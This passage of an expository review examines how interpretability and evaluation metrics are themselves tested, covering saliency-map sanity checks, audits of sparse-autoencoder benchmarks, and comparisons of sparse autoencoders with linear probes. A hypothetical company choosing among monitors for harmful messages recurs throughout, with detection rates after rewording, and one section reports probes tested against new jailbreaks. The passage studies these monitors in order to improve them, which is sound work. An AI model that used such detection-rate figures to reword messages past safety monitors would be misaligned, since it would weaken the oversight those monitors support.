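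The plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the class score, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop failed. It calculates the gradient in almost the same way but discards negative values as it works back through the network. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the GradCAM map, also failed. The two failing methods' maps did not change however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided Backprop's maps did change after label randomisation, but still marked most of the digit as relevant.

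Two other methods had mixed results. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. With both methods, the outline of the bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation. The rank correlation between the old and new maps also stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

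The researchers used an edge detector to explain why appearance had misled people. An edge detector uses neither the model nor the training data, yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps, especially those of Guided Backprop. Edges often coincide with the object that people expect the model to use, so they see a bird's outline and take it for the model's reason. Part of the resemblance comes from the network's design. In a simple network with one layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filters are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges show up even if the filters are random. Multiplying by the input image has a similar effect, because the image then dominates the map.

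### Are the sanity checks sound?

The first objection came before the full paper. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, replied to a workshop version that had found Integrated Gradients insensitive to the model's weights. They attributed this result to ignoring the signs of the relevance values and including black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image and always get a relevance of zero when the comparison image is black. Two maps that share so many zeros look alike whatever the network does. Even two random maps have a rank correlation above .8 when half their pixels are zero in both.

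Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels and found that randomising the output layer lowered the correlation to about .4. Two such maps would correlate about this much if their gradients were random, because both still contain the image's brightness. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero, as in the later paper. But the two researchers agreed that people look at pictures, not correlations, and that a poorly drawn map can hide the difference.

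Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task. In a standard digit image, the digit is the only object. A map for an untrained network may highlight it because nothing else is there, and a correct map for a trained network would highlight it too. The two maps would then match even if the method were sound.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the right map should differ from an untrained network's. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The maps from both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient now changed with the model and highlighted the relevant photograph. They concluded that the original failure may have come partly from the tasks, and that a fairer test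 may be too weak to distinguish between the methods.

This shows that Guided Backprop is not always independent of the model. It is less reassuring for people who work with ordinary photographs, because the maps for those barely changed. Yona and Greenfeld also rely mainly on example maps that readers compare by eye, the kind of evidence the 2018 paper warned about.

A rank reversal prompted the next challenge. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the weight test with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The occlusion test blurs the 30 regions that a map marks as most relevant and measures how far the model's confidence drops. Guided Backprop did worse than the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients on the weight test, but clearly better than all three on the occlusion test.

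Binder and colleagues gave two reasons to distrust the first ranking. One is that the weight test favors noisy maps. SSIM, a common measure of similarity between maps, depends on how strongly the two maps vary together from pixel to pixel. Two maps of unrelated random noise do not vary together, so their similarity score is very low and they pass easily. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which may explain part of their good results.

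The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. In one such network, the class scores remained strongly correlated with their original values after the researchers randomised a late layer. A faithful map should hardly change in that case, so a method could get a better score by being less faithful.

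This second reason is weaker at the end of the procedure, when no trained layers remain, and in the original experiments Guided Backprop's maps had not changed even then. The occlusion test isn't a secure reference standard either. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that it gives the model unnatural images, and the conflicting deletion tests of Tomsett and colleagues are another reason for caution. Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

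Later work made the test fairer but did not settle where a pass should begin. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions. The first averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to remove noise. This made gradient-based methods look worse and barely affected Guided Backprop. The second compares how disordered a map is before and after the researchers randomise the whole network, and its score is

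(ξ_random − ξ_trained)/ξ_trained,

where ξ is the entropy of the map's values, a measure of how evenly they spread over the possible range. The map for a random network should contain less information and so have higher entropy.

On the second revision, Guided Backprop ranked above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 order. But a random map, which should always come last, sometimes ranked slightly above GradCAM and two other methods. Hedström and colleagues found that every real method changed at least a little when they randomised the network, so all passed the simple yes-or-no test, though all scored poorly in absolute terms. A veto that requires only some change would therefore exclude none of these methods. A stricter veto would need a cut-off that nobody has justified.

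The result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) examined an image classifier with a built-in explanation map. After randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was .963, which suggests that the map doesn't depend on the model's weights. But the most relevant tenth of the image in the old map overlapped with that in the new map by only .109, close to the .10 expected by chance, which suggests that the map does depend on the weights.

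Researchers still use the tests, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats weight randomisation as a complementary check because the test has known shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both original tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

None of these critics defends a method that ignores the model. An edge detector returns the same map after any randomisation, so it fails under every reasonable choice of task and similarity measure. The evidence therefore supports ruling out a tool in this extreme case, but the 2018 results don't justify ruling out Guided Backprop for every purpose.

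### Costs of a veto

Requiring a tool to pass many tests will exclude some sound tools by accident. If each of ten tests wrongly fails a sound tool 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, the tool passes all ten with probability .95¹⁰ = .60, so the company rejects it 40% of the time. With twenty tests, the company rejects it 64% of the time. Under a veto rule, one error is enough to reject the tool, whereas independent errors tend to cancel out in a majority vote. With ten tests, the rejection rate can range from 5%, if the errors always occur together, to 50%, if no two ever do.

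With ten independent tests, keeping the total at 5% means each test can wrongly fail a sound tool only about 0.5% of the time. Making the tests this lenient would also let more defective tools through. Alternatively, a tool could be excluded only if it fails the same test twice on fresh data. The chance of a wrongful failure would then fall to 0.25% on one test and about 2.5% across all ten. Retesting reduces only random error, however. If the test is invalid, as Yona and Greenfeld suspect of the weight test on simple images, a sound tool will probably fail again. A short list of vetoes, limited to properties the task requires, is better protection.

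Thresholds can be as arbitrary as weights. If the company lowered its minimum from .65 to .60 for detection kept after rewording, B would pass as well as C. Some limits have a practical basis. A company that receives 200,000 harmless messages a day and can review 2,000 false alarms has a good reason to cap the false-alarm rate at 1%. It is harder to justify accepting .65 after rewording but rejecting .64.

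C's pass is also uncertain. If its score of .68 comes from 100 reworded messages, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about .60, below the required .65. C would then fail too under Lonkar's approach, and the company would need about 650 messages with the same result to show that C meets the minimum. So a strict veto can reject an adequate tool for lack of evidence.

When every candidate fails, supporters of vetoes would say that the company should delay or restrict its product, much as OpenAI decided to let behaviour problems block a launch. This is reasonable if the product can wait. If the product is already in use, rejecting all three monitors leaves it with none, even though C would catch 60% of the bad messages at the chosen false-alarm rate. The company could use C temporarily and add human checks, but it should admit that it has waived the requirement.

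A veto also makes an invalid metric more dangerous. One bad metric can move a tool's score by at most .10 in an equal-weight average of ten metrics that run from 0 to 1, but it can exclude the best tool if it is a required test. Before using a metric as a veto, the company should at least check that it rejects tools that ought to fail, such as the random baselines researchers use with sparse autoencoders.

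## Testing the metrics before trusting their rankings

Suppose the company in the invented example adds a useless fourth monitor to its table. Monitor D gives each account a fixed random score and flags every message from the top 1% of accounts. It never reads the messages, so after rewording it still catches 100% of the bad messages it originally caught. D beats the other three monitors on "detection kept after rewording". It would also meet the minimum of .65 that excludes monitor B.

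The metric has this fault because it leaves out how many bad messages a monitor caught originally, which for D was only 1%. The company could instead measure the share of all bad messages that a monitor catches after rewording. This gives the earlier figures of 34% for A, 42% for B and 41% for C, and 1% for D. The new metric ranks the real monitors B, C, A, which is also their order on detection at 1% false alarms. The old one ranked them A, C, B, so the change removes the rank reversal between those two columns. It also changes the plain average, where B now leads with .685, followed by C with .640 and A, the previous leader, with .628.

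People who favour meta-evaluation suspect that many rank reversals come from faulty metrics. Averaging the metrics or giving one a veto doesn't correct those faults. They think the company should test its metrics, repair or drop those that fail, and only then decide how to combine the rest.

### What a sound metric should do

Chanin lists five requirements for an SAE metric, and they apply with little change to metrics for other tools:

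- Where researchers know the true quality of each tool, better tools should score higher.
- A tool's score should rise as its training progresses.
- The same tool should get about the same score when someone repeats the test with a new random seed.
- Differences between tools should be clearly larger than the metric's own random variation.
- The ranking should stay the same when someone changes a setting that is not supposed to matter.

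Only the requirement about true quality directly tests a metric's validity, and it is also the hardest to check for real tools.

Saliency metrics often fail the requirement about settings. Many of them cover up pixels, so the user has to choose a filling to replace them. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) tried black, white and two other fillings. For Selectivity, the rankings under different fillings always had a Kendall's tau above .85. For Pixel Flipping, which works in much the same way, tau was sometimes below .2, so a researcher could get a rank reversal from that metric alone by changing the filling.

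### The SAEBench audit

Chanin audited six metrics from SAEBench, the standard set of benchmarks for SAEs. Two are versions of sparse probing, one with 5 datasets and one with 113. A third, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), switches off the features tied to one concept.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a bias, for example from data in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the SAE features most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. RAVEL tests whether changing an SAE's features can make a language model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. In automated interpretation, one language model describes what a feature responds to, and a second uses the description to predict where the feature will be active.

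Chanin tested these metrics in three ways, because no single set of SAEs could test all five requirements. The first test measured noise by running each metric five times on the same SAE. If the five scores have a standard deviation of s, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93 × s for the gap to be significant at the 95% level. The multiplier would be 2.77 if Chanin knew the noise exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate. For TPP at its standard setting, which switches off ten features, the required gap is about .04, which is larger than the average score of .025. Averaging three runs of each SAE reduces the required gap by at least 40%.

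In the second test, Chanin trained four SAEs of deliberately different designs and saved 28 versions of each during training. Scores on sparse probing and automated interpretation rose throughout. TPP scores fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more features switched off, and SCR scores fell for two of the four even at the standard setting of ten. Anyone who relied on those TPP and SCR scores would conclude that training was making the SAEs worse.

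For the four similar SAE variants, each trained from three seeds, Chanin also calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the variant, the seed and the moment in training. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only 7 of 34 scores. Pure noise exceeds 20% less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven scores measure how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activity, which is weak evidence of whether people can interpret its features. The other three were one RAVEL score and two settings of the larger version of sparse probing.

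This helps explain why average agreement between metrics fell from +.44 for very different SAEs to +.08 for similar ones. Among the similar ones, even the one-feature and ten-feature versions of standard sparse probing were negatively correlated (−.4).

On nine of the 34 scores, every seed produced a different winner. These include SCR and TPP at their standard settings and the larger version of sparse probing at one setting. If the winner for each seed were chosen at random from the four variants, all three winners would differ with probability (4 × 3 × 2)/4³ = .375, so about 13 of the 34 scores would show this pattern, more than the nine observed. Chanin therefore treats the changing winners as an illustration and relies on the breakdown of the variation as evidence.

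For the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Chanin could then compare a metric's scores with how closely each SAE's features matched the known ones. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin could not test them this way.

| Metric | Smallest reliable gap | Score during training | Rank correlation with true quality |
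|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, both versions | .004 to .035 | rises | +.49 to +.87 |
| Automated interpretation | .016 | rises | untested |
| RAVEL, best score | .004 | rises | untested |
| SCR, 10 features off | .031 | falls for 2 of 4 SAEs | +.65 |
| SCR, 500 features off | .086 | falls | −.64 |
| TPP, 10 features off | about .04 | rises slightly | −.03 |
| TPP, 500 features off | .039 | falls | +.60 |

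Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP at all. SCR ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even though SCR's correlation at the standard setting was a respectable +.65. With more features switched off, better SAEs tended to score lower, so an average that includes SCR at that setting would tend to favor worse tools.

Sparse probing did best but distinguished poorly between good SAEs. On its simplest tasks, almost every trained SAE had accuracy above .99, while their true quality ranged from .56 to .79, where a perfect SAE scores 1.

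Measures of quality can disagree even when the truth is known. Chanin used two measures of true quality: whether an SAE's features point in the right directions, and whether they are active at the right times. As SAEs used more features at once, the direction measure held steady or rose, while the timing measure mostly fell. TPP with 500 features off had a correlation of +.60 with the direction measure and −.49 with the timing measure. Chanin let a metric pass if it tracked either one, which seems fair, but someone who needs features to be active only at the right times should be stricter.

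### Baselines that ought to lose

We can test a metric with fewer resources by scoring a random baseline. This works for SAEs, which have two parts. The encoder determines which features are active and how strongly. The decoder stores a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones to reconstruct the model's original activity.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with one part largely fixed at random values. In one version, the decoder's directions never changed. In another, each direction could turn at most about 37 degrees from its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least .8). In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random while its thresholds and the decoder were trained. If the usual metrics show that an SAE has found meaningful features, ordinary SAEs should beat these baselines easily.

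An ordinary SAE scored about the same as the baseline on three metrics: .90 versus .87 for interpretability, .72 versus .69 for sparse probing, and .72 versus .73 for editing facts with RAVEL.

These figures slightly overstate the baselines because they show the best baseline for each metric. The .69 for probing came from the SAE with a fixed decoder, which scored .55 for editing. The .73 for editing came from the SAE whose directions could move slightly, which scored .66 for probing. Across two language models and several designs, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. So the metrics do respond to learning, but the differences are often small.

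The baselines were also only partly random, and the part of each that could still learn may have learned something useful. Chanin tested an SAE whose weights were all random, and it scored lower than the trained SAE on every metric. Sparse probing fell from .858 to .744 and automated interpretation from .790 to .694. Sparse probing is a yes-or-no task on which guessing gives .50, so the random SAE kept about two-thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing without any learning. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this happens because, among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance. They recommend training the baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each metric, which is much more informative than the raw score.

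A different kind of damage nearly reversed the verdict on the metrics. Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's decoder, so that each feature had another feature's direction. Sparse probing stayed at about .86 and automated interpretation at .79, because both use only the encoder. RAVEL fell from .697 to .290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. TPP started at only .046 with a standard deviation of .029, so its fall is less convincing. SCR exposed a defect that sparse probing cannot detect, so someone who wants to use an SAE's directions to change a model's behaviour should not rely on sparse probing alone, even though it did best in the rest of the audit.

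Researchers have used the same approach for longer with saliency maps. In 2023, Stassin and colleagues scored nine real saliency methods and three dummies (random noise, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image) on 14 metrics. None of the dummies depends on what the classifier does, so all three should do badly on any metric of fidelity. Yet no fidelity metric ranked all three near the bottom for every classifier and dataset. Pixel Flipping and Selectivity both gave random noise a good rank on one widely used network. Selectivity was the metric whose rankings barely changed with the filling, so stable rankings are not enough to show that a metric is sound.

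A dummy should rank high on some metrics, however. The central blob never changes, so it should come first on metrics that measure whether a map stays the same when the image changes slightly. Binder and colleagues pointed out that random noise easily passes the weight-randomisation test. The researcher therefore has to decide in advance where each dummy should rank. One stability metric failed even by this standard, because it rated the edge detector among the best methods although edges shift with small changes to the image.

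### Testing metrics without known answers

Nobody has a list of correct saliency maps for real classifiers. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) designed MetaQuantus, which tests metrics without one. It first makes small changes to the image or the network's weights that leave the classifier's prediction the same, and checks whether the metric's scores and rankings also stay the same. It then makes changes large enough to alter the prediction, and checks whether the scores drop. Each test produces two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the scores and one for the rankings, and the metric's overall result is the average of all four.

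None of the ten metrics tested on ImageNet photographs scored close to 1. Their scores ranged from .48 for Faithfulness Correlation to .70 for Pixel Flipping. Each score is an average of four numbers, which can be very uneven. One metric, which measures how complex a map is, ranked the methods identically after every small change, for a perfect 1.00. After large changes to the image, its scores moved in the expected direction only 22% of the time, but its overall score was still .56. Anyone who uses MetaQuantus should therefore look at the four numbers separately. The test with large changes may also be unfair to this metric, since it is unclear why such a change should make a map look more or less complex.

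Pixel Flipping had the best result in MetaQuantus, yet it was one of the two fidelity metrics that ranked random noise well in the dummy experiment. The two studies used different networks, which may explain part of the conflict. Hedström and colleagues also accept that without correct maps, they can test a metric's reliability but not its validity.

Other researchers have tried to create cases where the correct answer is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited language models to produce pairs of explanations, one faithful and one not, and counts how often a metric prefers the faithful one. For example, if a model correctly denies that Rihanna is a researcher on the basis that she is a singer, an explanation that cites her album sales would be unfaithful. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) builds tasks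 with a known correct explanation and compares each method's explanation with it directly, so it needs no fidelity metric. It also reports that earlier studies consistently found many popular metrics unreliable.

### What machine translation can teach

Researchers in machine translation have tested their metrics against human ratings every year for almost two decades. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the practice to a series of shared tasks that became popular around 2007. These tasks measure whether a metric picks the better of two translations of the same passage (segment-level agreement) and whether it ranks whole translation systems correctly (system-level agreement).

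A metric can be good at system level, where it ranks whole systems, even if it is poor at segment level, where it compares translations of a single sentence. Suppose two systems, P and Q, each translate 10,000 sentences, and P's version is better 60% of the time. A metric that picks the better version only 60% of the time, with errors that favour neither system, will score P's version higher in .6 × .6 + .4 × .4 = 52% of cases. Over 10,000 sentences, that is almost certainly enough to rank P first.

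Now suppose P is better 55% of the time, and a second metric picks the better version in 85% of cases. If all its errors favour Q, perhaps because Q writes longer sentences, it will score P higher only 55 − 15 = 40% of the time and wrongly rank Q first, even though it is far more accurate than the first metric on single sentences.

Choosing the better of two AI models requires system-level agreement, but segment-level agreement is more relevant for best-of-N sampling, which compares answers to the same prompt.

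Gehrmann thinks people who evaluate reward models could borrow several practices from translation evaluation. They could report segment-level results, set rules for ties, and check calibration, meaning whether a score gap of a given size always reflects a similar difference in quality. A reward model can pick the better answer every time and still give a trivial improvement ten times the score gap of an important one. A benchmark that counts only correct picks would miss this problem, which can matter when training uses the size of the score.

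Gehrmann also classifies the accuracy figure in RewardBench 2 as closer to a system-level result. This is debatable because the benchmark compares answers to the same prompt, but the point about calibration holds either way.

It also helps to include older metrics as baselines. One multilingual benchmark for reward models includes difficult translation comparisons, and its creators concluded that reward models needed more sophisticated methods to handle them, but they had not tried any translation metric. Gehrmann tested one that was three years old and had only 550 million parameters. For translations from English into Chinese, it picked the better version 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, so it was not better overall, but the test showed that older work had already closed part of the supposed gap.

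All of this takes human ratings as the reference standard, which is only as good as the raters.

### Reversals without a faulty metric

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, object that two metrics can reverse a ranking even when neither is faulty. Their examples include sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which both test an explanation made up of selected words. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when it sees only those words, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when it sees the text without them, so a large drop is good.

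A classifier might give a probability of .9 that the message "I will hurt you. I will burn your house down" is a threat. One explanation selects the whole first sentence. That sentence scores .9 on its own, but the message also scores .9 without it, because the second sentence is also a threat, so both drops are zero. Another explanation selects only "hurt" and "burn". Those two words might score .6 on their own, and the message might score .1 without them, giving drops of .3 and .8. Sufficiency favours the first explanation and comprehensiveness favours the second.

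Neither metric is wrong. The first explanation identifies words that were enough for the decision, and the second identifies words the decision depended on. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a metric can be reliable and still define faithfulness wrongly for a given use. They look for the right definition in the setting, such as the rules on what a US lender must tell a rejected loan applicant.

This is a good reason not to assume that every reversal means a metric is bad. It also applies to tests with known answers, since whoever builds the test has to decide what counts as a correct explanation. But a metric that ranks random noise above real explanations is still bad, because no reasonable definition of faithfulness would support that ranking.

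### Who tests the tests?

Some tests of a metric rely on facts that are easier to establish than the quality of a real tool. For example, we don't need a theory of monitoring to know that monitor D is useless, so a metric that ranks it first is a bad guide to which monitor to buy. The tests presumably need testing too, with no obvious place to stop, but this regress is less serious in practice when the facts are this easy to check.

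Such tests can show that a metric fails, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it works. Shuffling the decoder and following SAEs through training led to different verdicts on SCR, as did MetaQuantus and the dummy maps on Pixel Flipping. When tests conflict, someone has to judge which failure matters for the job, so meta-evaluation solves only part of the original problem of choosing between conflicting metrics. It's still worth doing, because a specific failure, such as a metric not using the decoder, gives people something concrete to discuss.

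A metric that works on artificial data also may not work on a real language model. Chanin repeated the third test on three altered versions of the artificial data, and SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from +.90 on one version to −.10 on another. Each version had only five trained SAEs, so chance may explain some of this variation, though Chanin thinks it cannot explain all of it. Poor results on artificial data may not carry over either. With the damaged and perfect SAEs included, TPP's correlation was +.18 on the original data but between +.65 and +.77 on the altered versions.

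Korznikov and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 true features. When all features were equally common, three designs reconstructed the data fairly well but found almost none of the features (one found 3). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK found 43% and the others found 7 to 9%.

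On a real language model, partly frozen versions of TopK scored about as well as the ordinary version. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the artificial data. But they had just argued that the metrics for real models cannot show whether an SAE has found true features, so similar scores on those metrics cannot show whether TopK's advantage has gone.

The artificial data still shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the true features. This matters for Chanin's audit, where reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly than any other metric. If Chanin had looked only at noise and separation, reconstruction error would have seemed the best metric.

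### When no metric survives

For similar SAEs, meta-evaluation may leave a researcher with almost no metrics to trust. Even the most reliable metric Chanin tested, the larger version of sparse probing, was poor at separating variants of one design. Critics might say that a method that rejects every metric doesn't help someone who has to choose a tool today.

Improving the metrics is part of the answer. The larger version of sparse probing is reliable largely because it uses 113 datasets instead of 5, and Chanin expects similar changes to help elsewhere. Averaging over several seeds also helps, though it takes more computation. The company with three monitors could do much of this cheaply. It could rerun each test on new messages, add a monitor like D, and plant some bad messages so that it knows the right answers.

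If the remaining metrics still cannot separate two tools, the result is a tie, and the company can choose on price or speed. A tie does not prove that the tools are equally good. The SAEs with near-perfect probing accuracy, for example, differed widely in true quality. To look for a difference that the metrics miss, the company would have to try both tools on the work it wants them to do. Researchers have tested SAEs this way, comparing them with simple classifiers on practical tasks.

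## Judging each tool by the task it will do

Some people would try the tools on the actual job even if every metric had passed its checks. A metric is a proxy for what somebody wants a tool to do, such as catching harmful requests or exposing a flaw in a classifier. A company that can measure that directly doesn't have to decide how much weight to give AUROC. The trial should include a simple alternative, because a complicated tool isn't worth using if a simple one does just as well. People who hold this view don't expect any tool to be best at everything, and they suspect that many rank reversals arise because somebody asked which tool is best without specifying the task.

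*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives some formal support for this. It covers saliency methods whose relevance scores add up to the change in the model's output from a reference input, and whose map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients is one such method. For any moderately flexible family of models, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a model relies on a spurious feature. Once someone has defined the question, simply running the model many times on suitable inputs can do better. Like Arrow's theorem, this result doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

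### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

The best-documented example concerns SAEs. Researchers had mostly compared them on proxy metrics, especially how accurately an SAE reconstructs a model's activity. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) instead tested whether SAEs help with training probes, a job that people already do. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to detect something about the text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. A linear probe multiplies each number in that activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. An SAE probe replaces those numbers with 16 or 128 of the SAE's features, as in sparse probing.

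Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and simulated a person choosing a probe for each. The person tries five ordinary kinds of probe, picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and measures its AUROC on separate test data. The researchers then repeated this with SAE probes added to the options. If SAEs are useful, adding them should raise the test AUROC.

With plenty of balanced data, the simulated person chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to do better in hard conditions, where a probe built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, flipped up to half the training labels, and tested probes on text unlike the training text. On average, SAE probes gave no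 advantage in any of these conditions. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of .99, but scored only .64 when the test sentences were in French.

How often SAE probes won depended heavily on the strength of the alternative. At first, the probes read the model's activity only at the last token (a word or part of a word), and SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. When the researchers let SAE probes use each feature's strongest response anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%. That fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also read the whole text. In a post about the work, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels say that they wanted SAEs to win, but that promising results kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They also say that newer SAE designs reconstruct a model's activity better but don't make significantly better probes.

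In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar trial on a task closer to safety. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a language model, then tested them on unfamiliar requests. Some contained new jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's safety training. Others were harmful requests rewritten to be harmless, for example by asking only for synonyms of the key words.

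The linear probe had an AUROC above .999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about twenty features fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. When it trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity, AUROC fell by about .002 on familiar requests and .048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE seems to discard information that matters mainly in new situations. The linear probe's success was probably not specific to one model. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that harmful intent can be detected linearly in 12 models, and that 100 labelled examples of each class are enough.

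The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It said that its own trial would not have justified this alone, and pointed to other negative results, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues. It kept SAEs as a tool, partly because they had been useful in the same trial. The harmful and harmless training requests came from different datasets, and only the harmless set contained questions, so one of the SAE features that best separated them responded to question marks. The team removed such differences before the comparison. This probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned them, so the final scores understate what the SAE contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues had found a similar flaw in their own data, though an ordinary probe could also reveal that flaw with more work.

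### Known and unknown concepts

Neel Nanda, whose team made the decision, concluded more broadly in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses about a model, including unexpected ones. But he says they do worse than simple methods such as linear probes when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. If this is right, the ranking of the two tools reverses when the task changes, and an average over both tasks would be of little use to someone who has only one of them.

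Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, had already sorted the published results by task. SAEs did poorly when researchers named a concept in advance and well when researchers were trying to discover unknown concepts. For example, one group used an SAE to find what makes people click on headlines. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including asking a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

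Peng and colleagues give a plausible reason for the difference. An unreliable feature can still lead a researcher to a good idea, because the researcher can check the idea directly against the data. A monitor that relies on the same feature is wrong whenever the feature is. But they sorted a small number of results after the fact, and they accept that better SAEs may still compete on known concepts.

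### Finding a flaw that nobody suspects

Overseers often have to look for problems they can't name in advance. For example, an X-ray classifier may have learned to recognise a hospital's tag instead of a disease, and many people hoped that saliency maps would reveal this. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested that hope by deliberately adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as flawed if adding the signal to images from other classes switched more than 85% of its predictions to the class trained with it. In the sound networks, fewer than 10% switched.

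On X-rays of hands, the flawed networks' saliency maps highlighted the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, maps from the four saliency methods scored between .65 and .81 for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag. But maps from sound networks, which did not use the tag, still scored .46 to .61, so a user could easily have concluded that a sound network was flawed. Guided Backprop, which had failed the 2018 sanity checks, was the best of the four at highlighting a tag that the network used, but also the worst for these false positives. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

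The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw no explanation gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4. The median was 3 among those who saw a saliency map, a ranking of influential training images, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. A 3 is more cautious but not a rejection, and the ranking of training images also lowered the sound classifier's rating to 3. When the researchers warned people about possible spurious signals, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected the flawed classifier, with a median rating of 2.

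In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the metrics in this study were hard to interpret. On a toy task, maps of pure noise scored .965 for highlighting a known signal, while perfect maps scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had measured almost no similarity between random images, so this near-tie probably depends on the set-up, but it still counts against the metric.

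The reply's own method replaces the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each, then tested it on explanations from the rest. With maps from Integrated Gradients, the classifier's accuracy was .72 to .83 on one dataset and .99 or more on another, compared with .5 for guessing. It often succeeded even when the image did not contain the signal and a person would see nothing unusual in the map. Rankings of influential training images did better than Integrated Gradients on the first dataset, except possibly for small differences between signals, and clearly worse on the second.

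The two studies are compatible, because a map can contain information that people can't see. But the classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled as flawed or sound. An engineer with one network and no suspicions has no such labels, so the original finding is more relevant to them.

Newer work has not removed the difficulty. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes an emotion classifier trained on recordings with added coughs. The explanations located the coughs well, with an AUROC of .92, but they also gave coughs some importance when the classifier was trained on clean recordings. That may have been correct, since an unfamiliar noise can affect a classifier. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge, including for SAEs.

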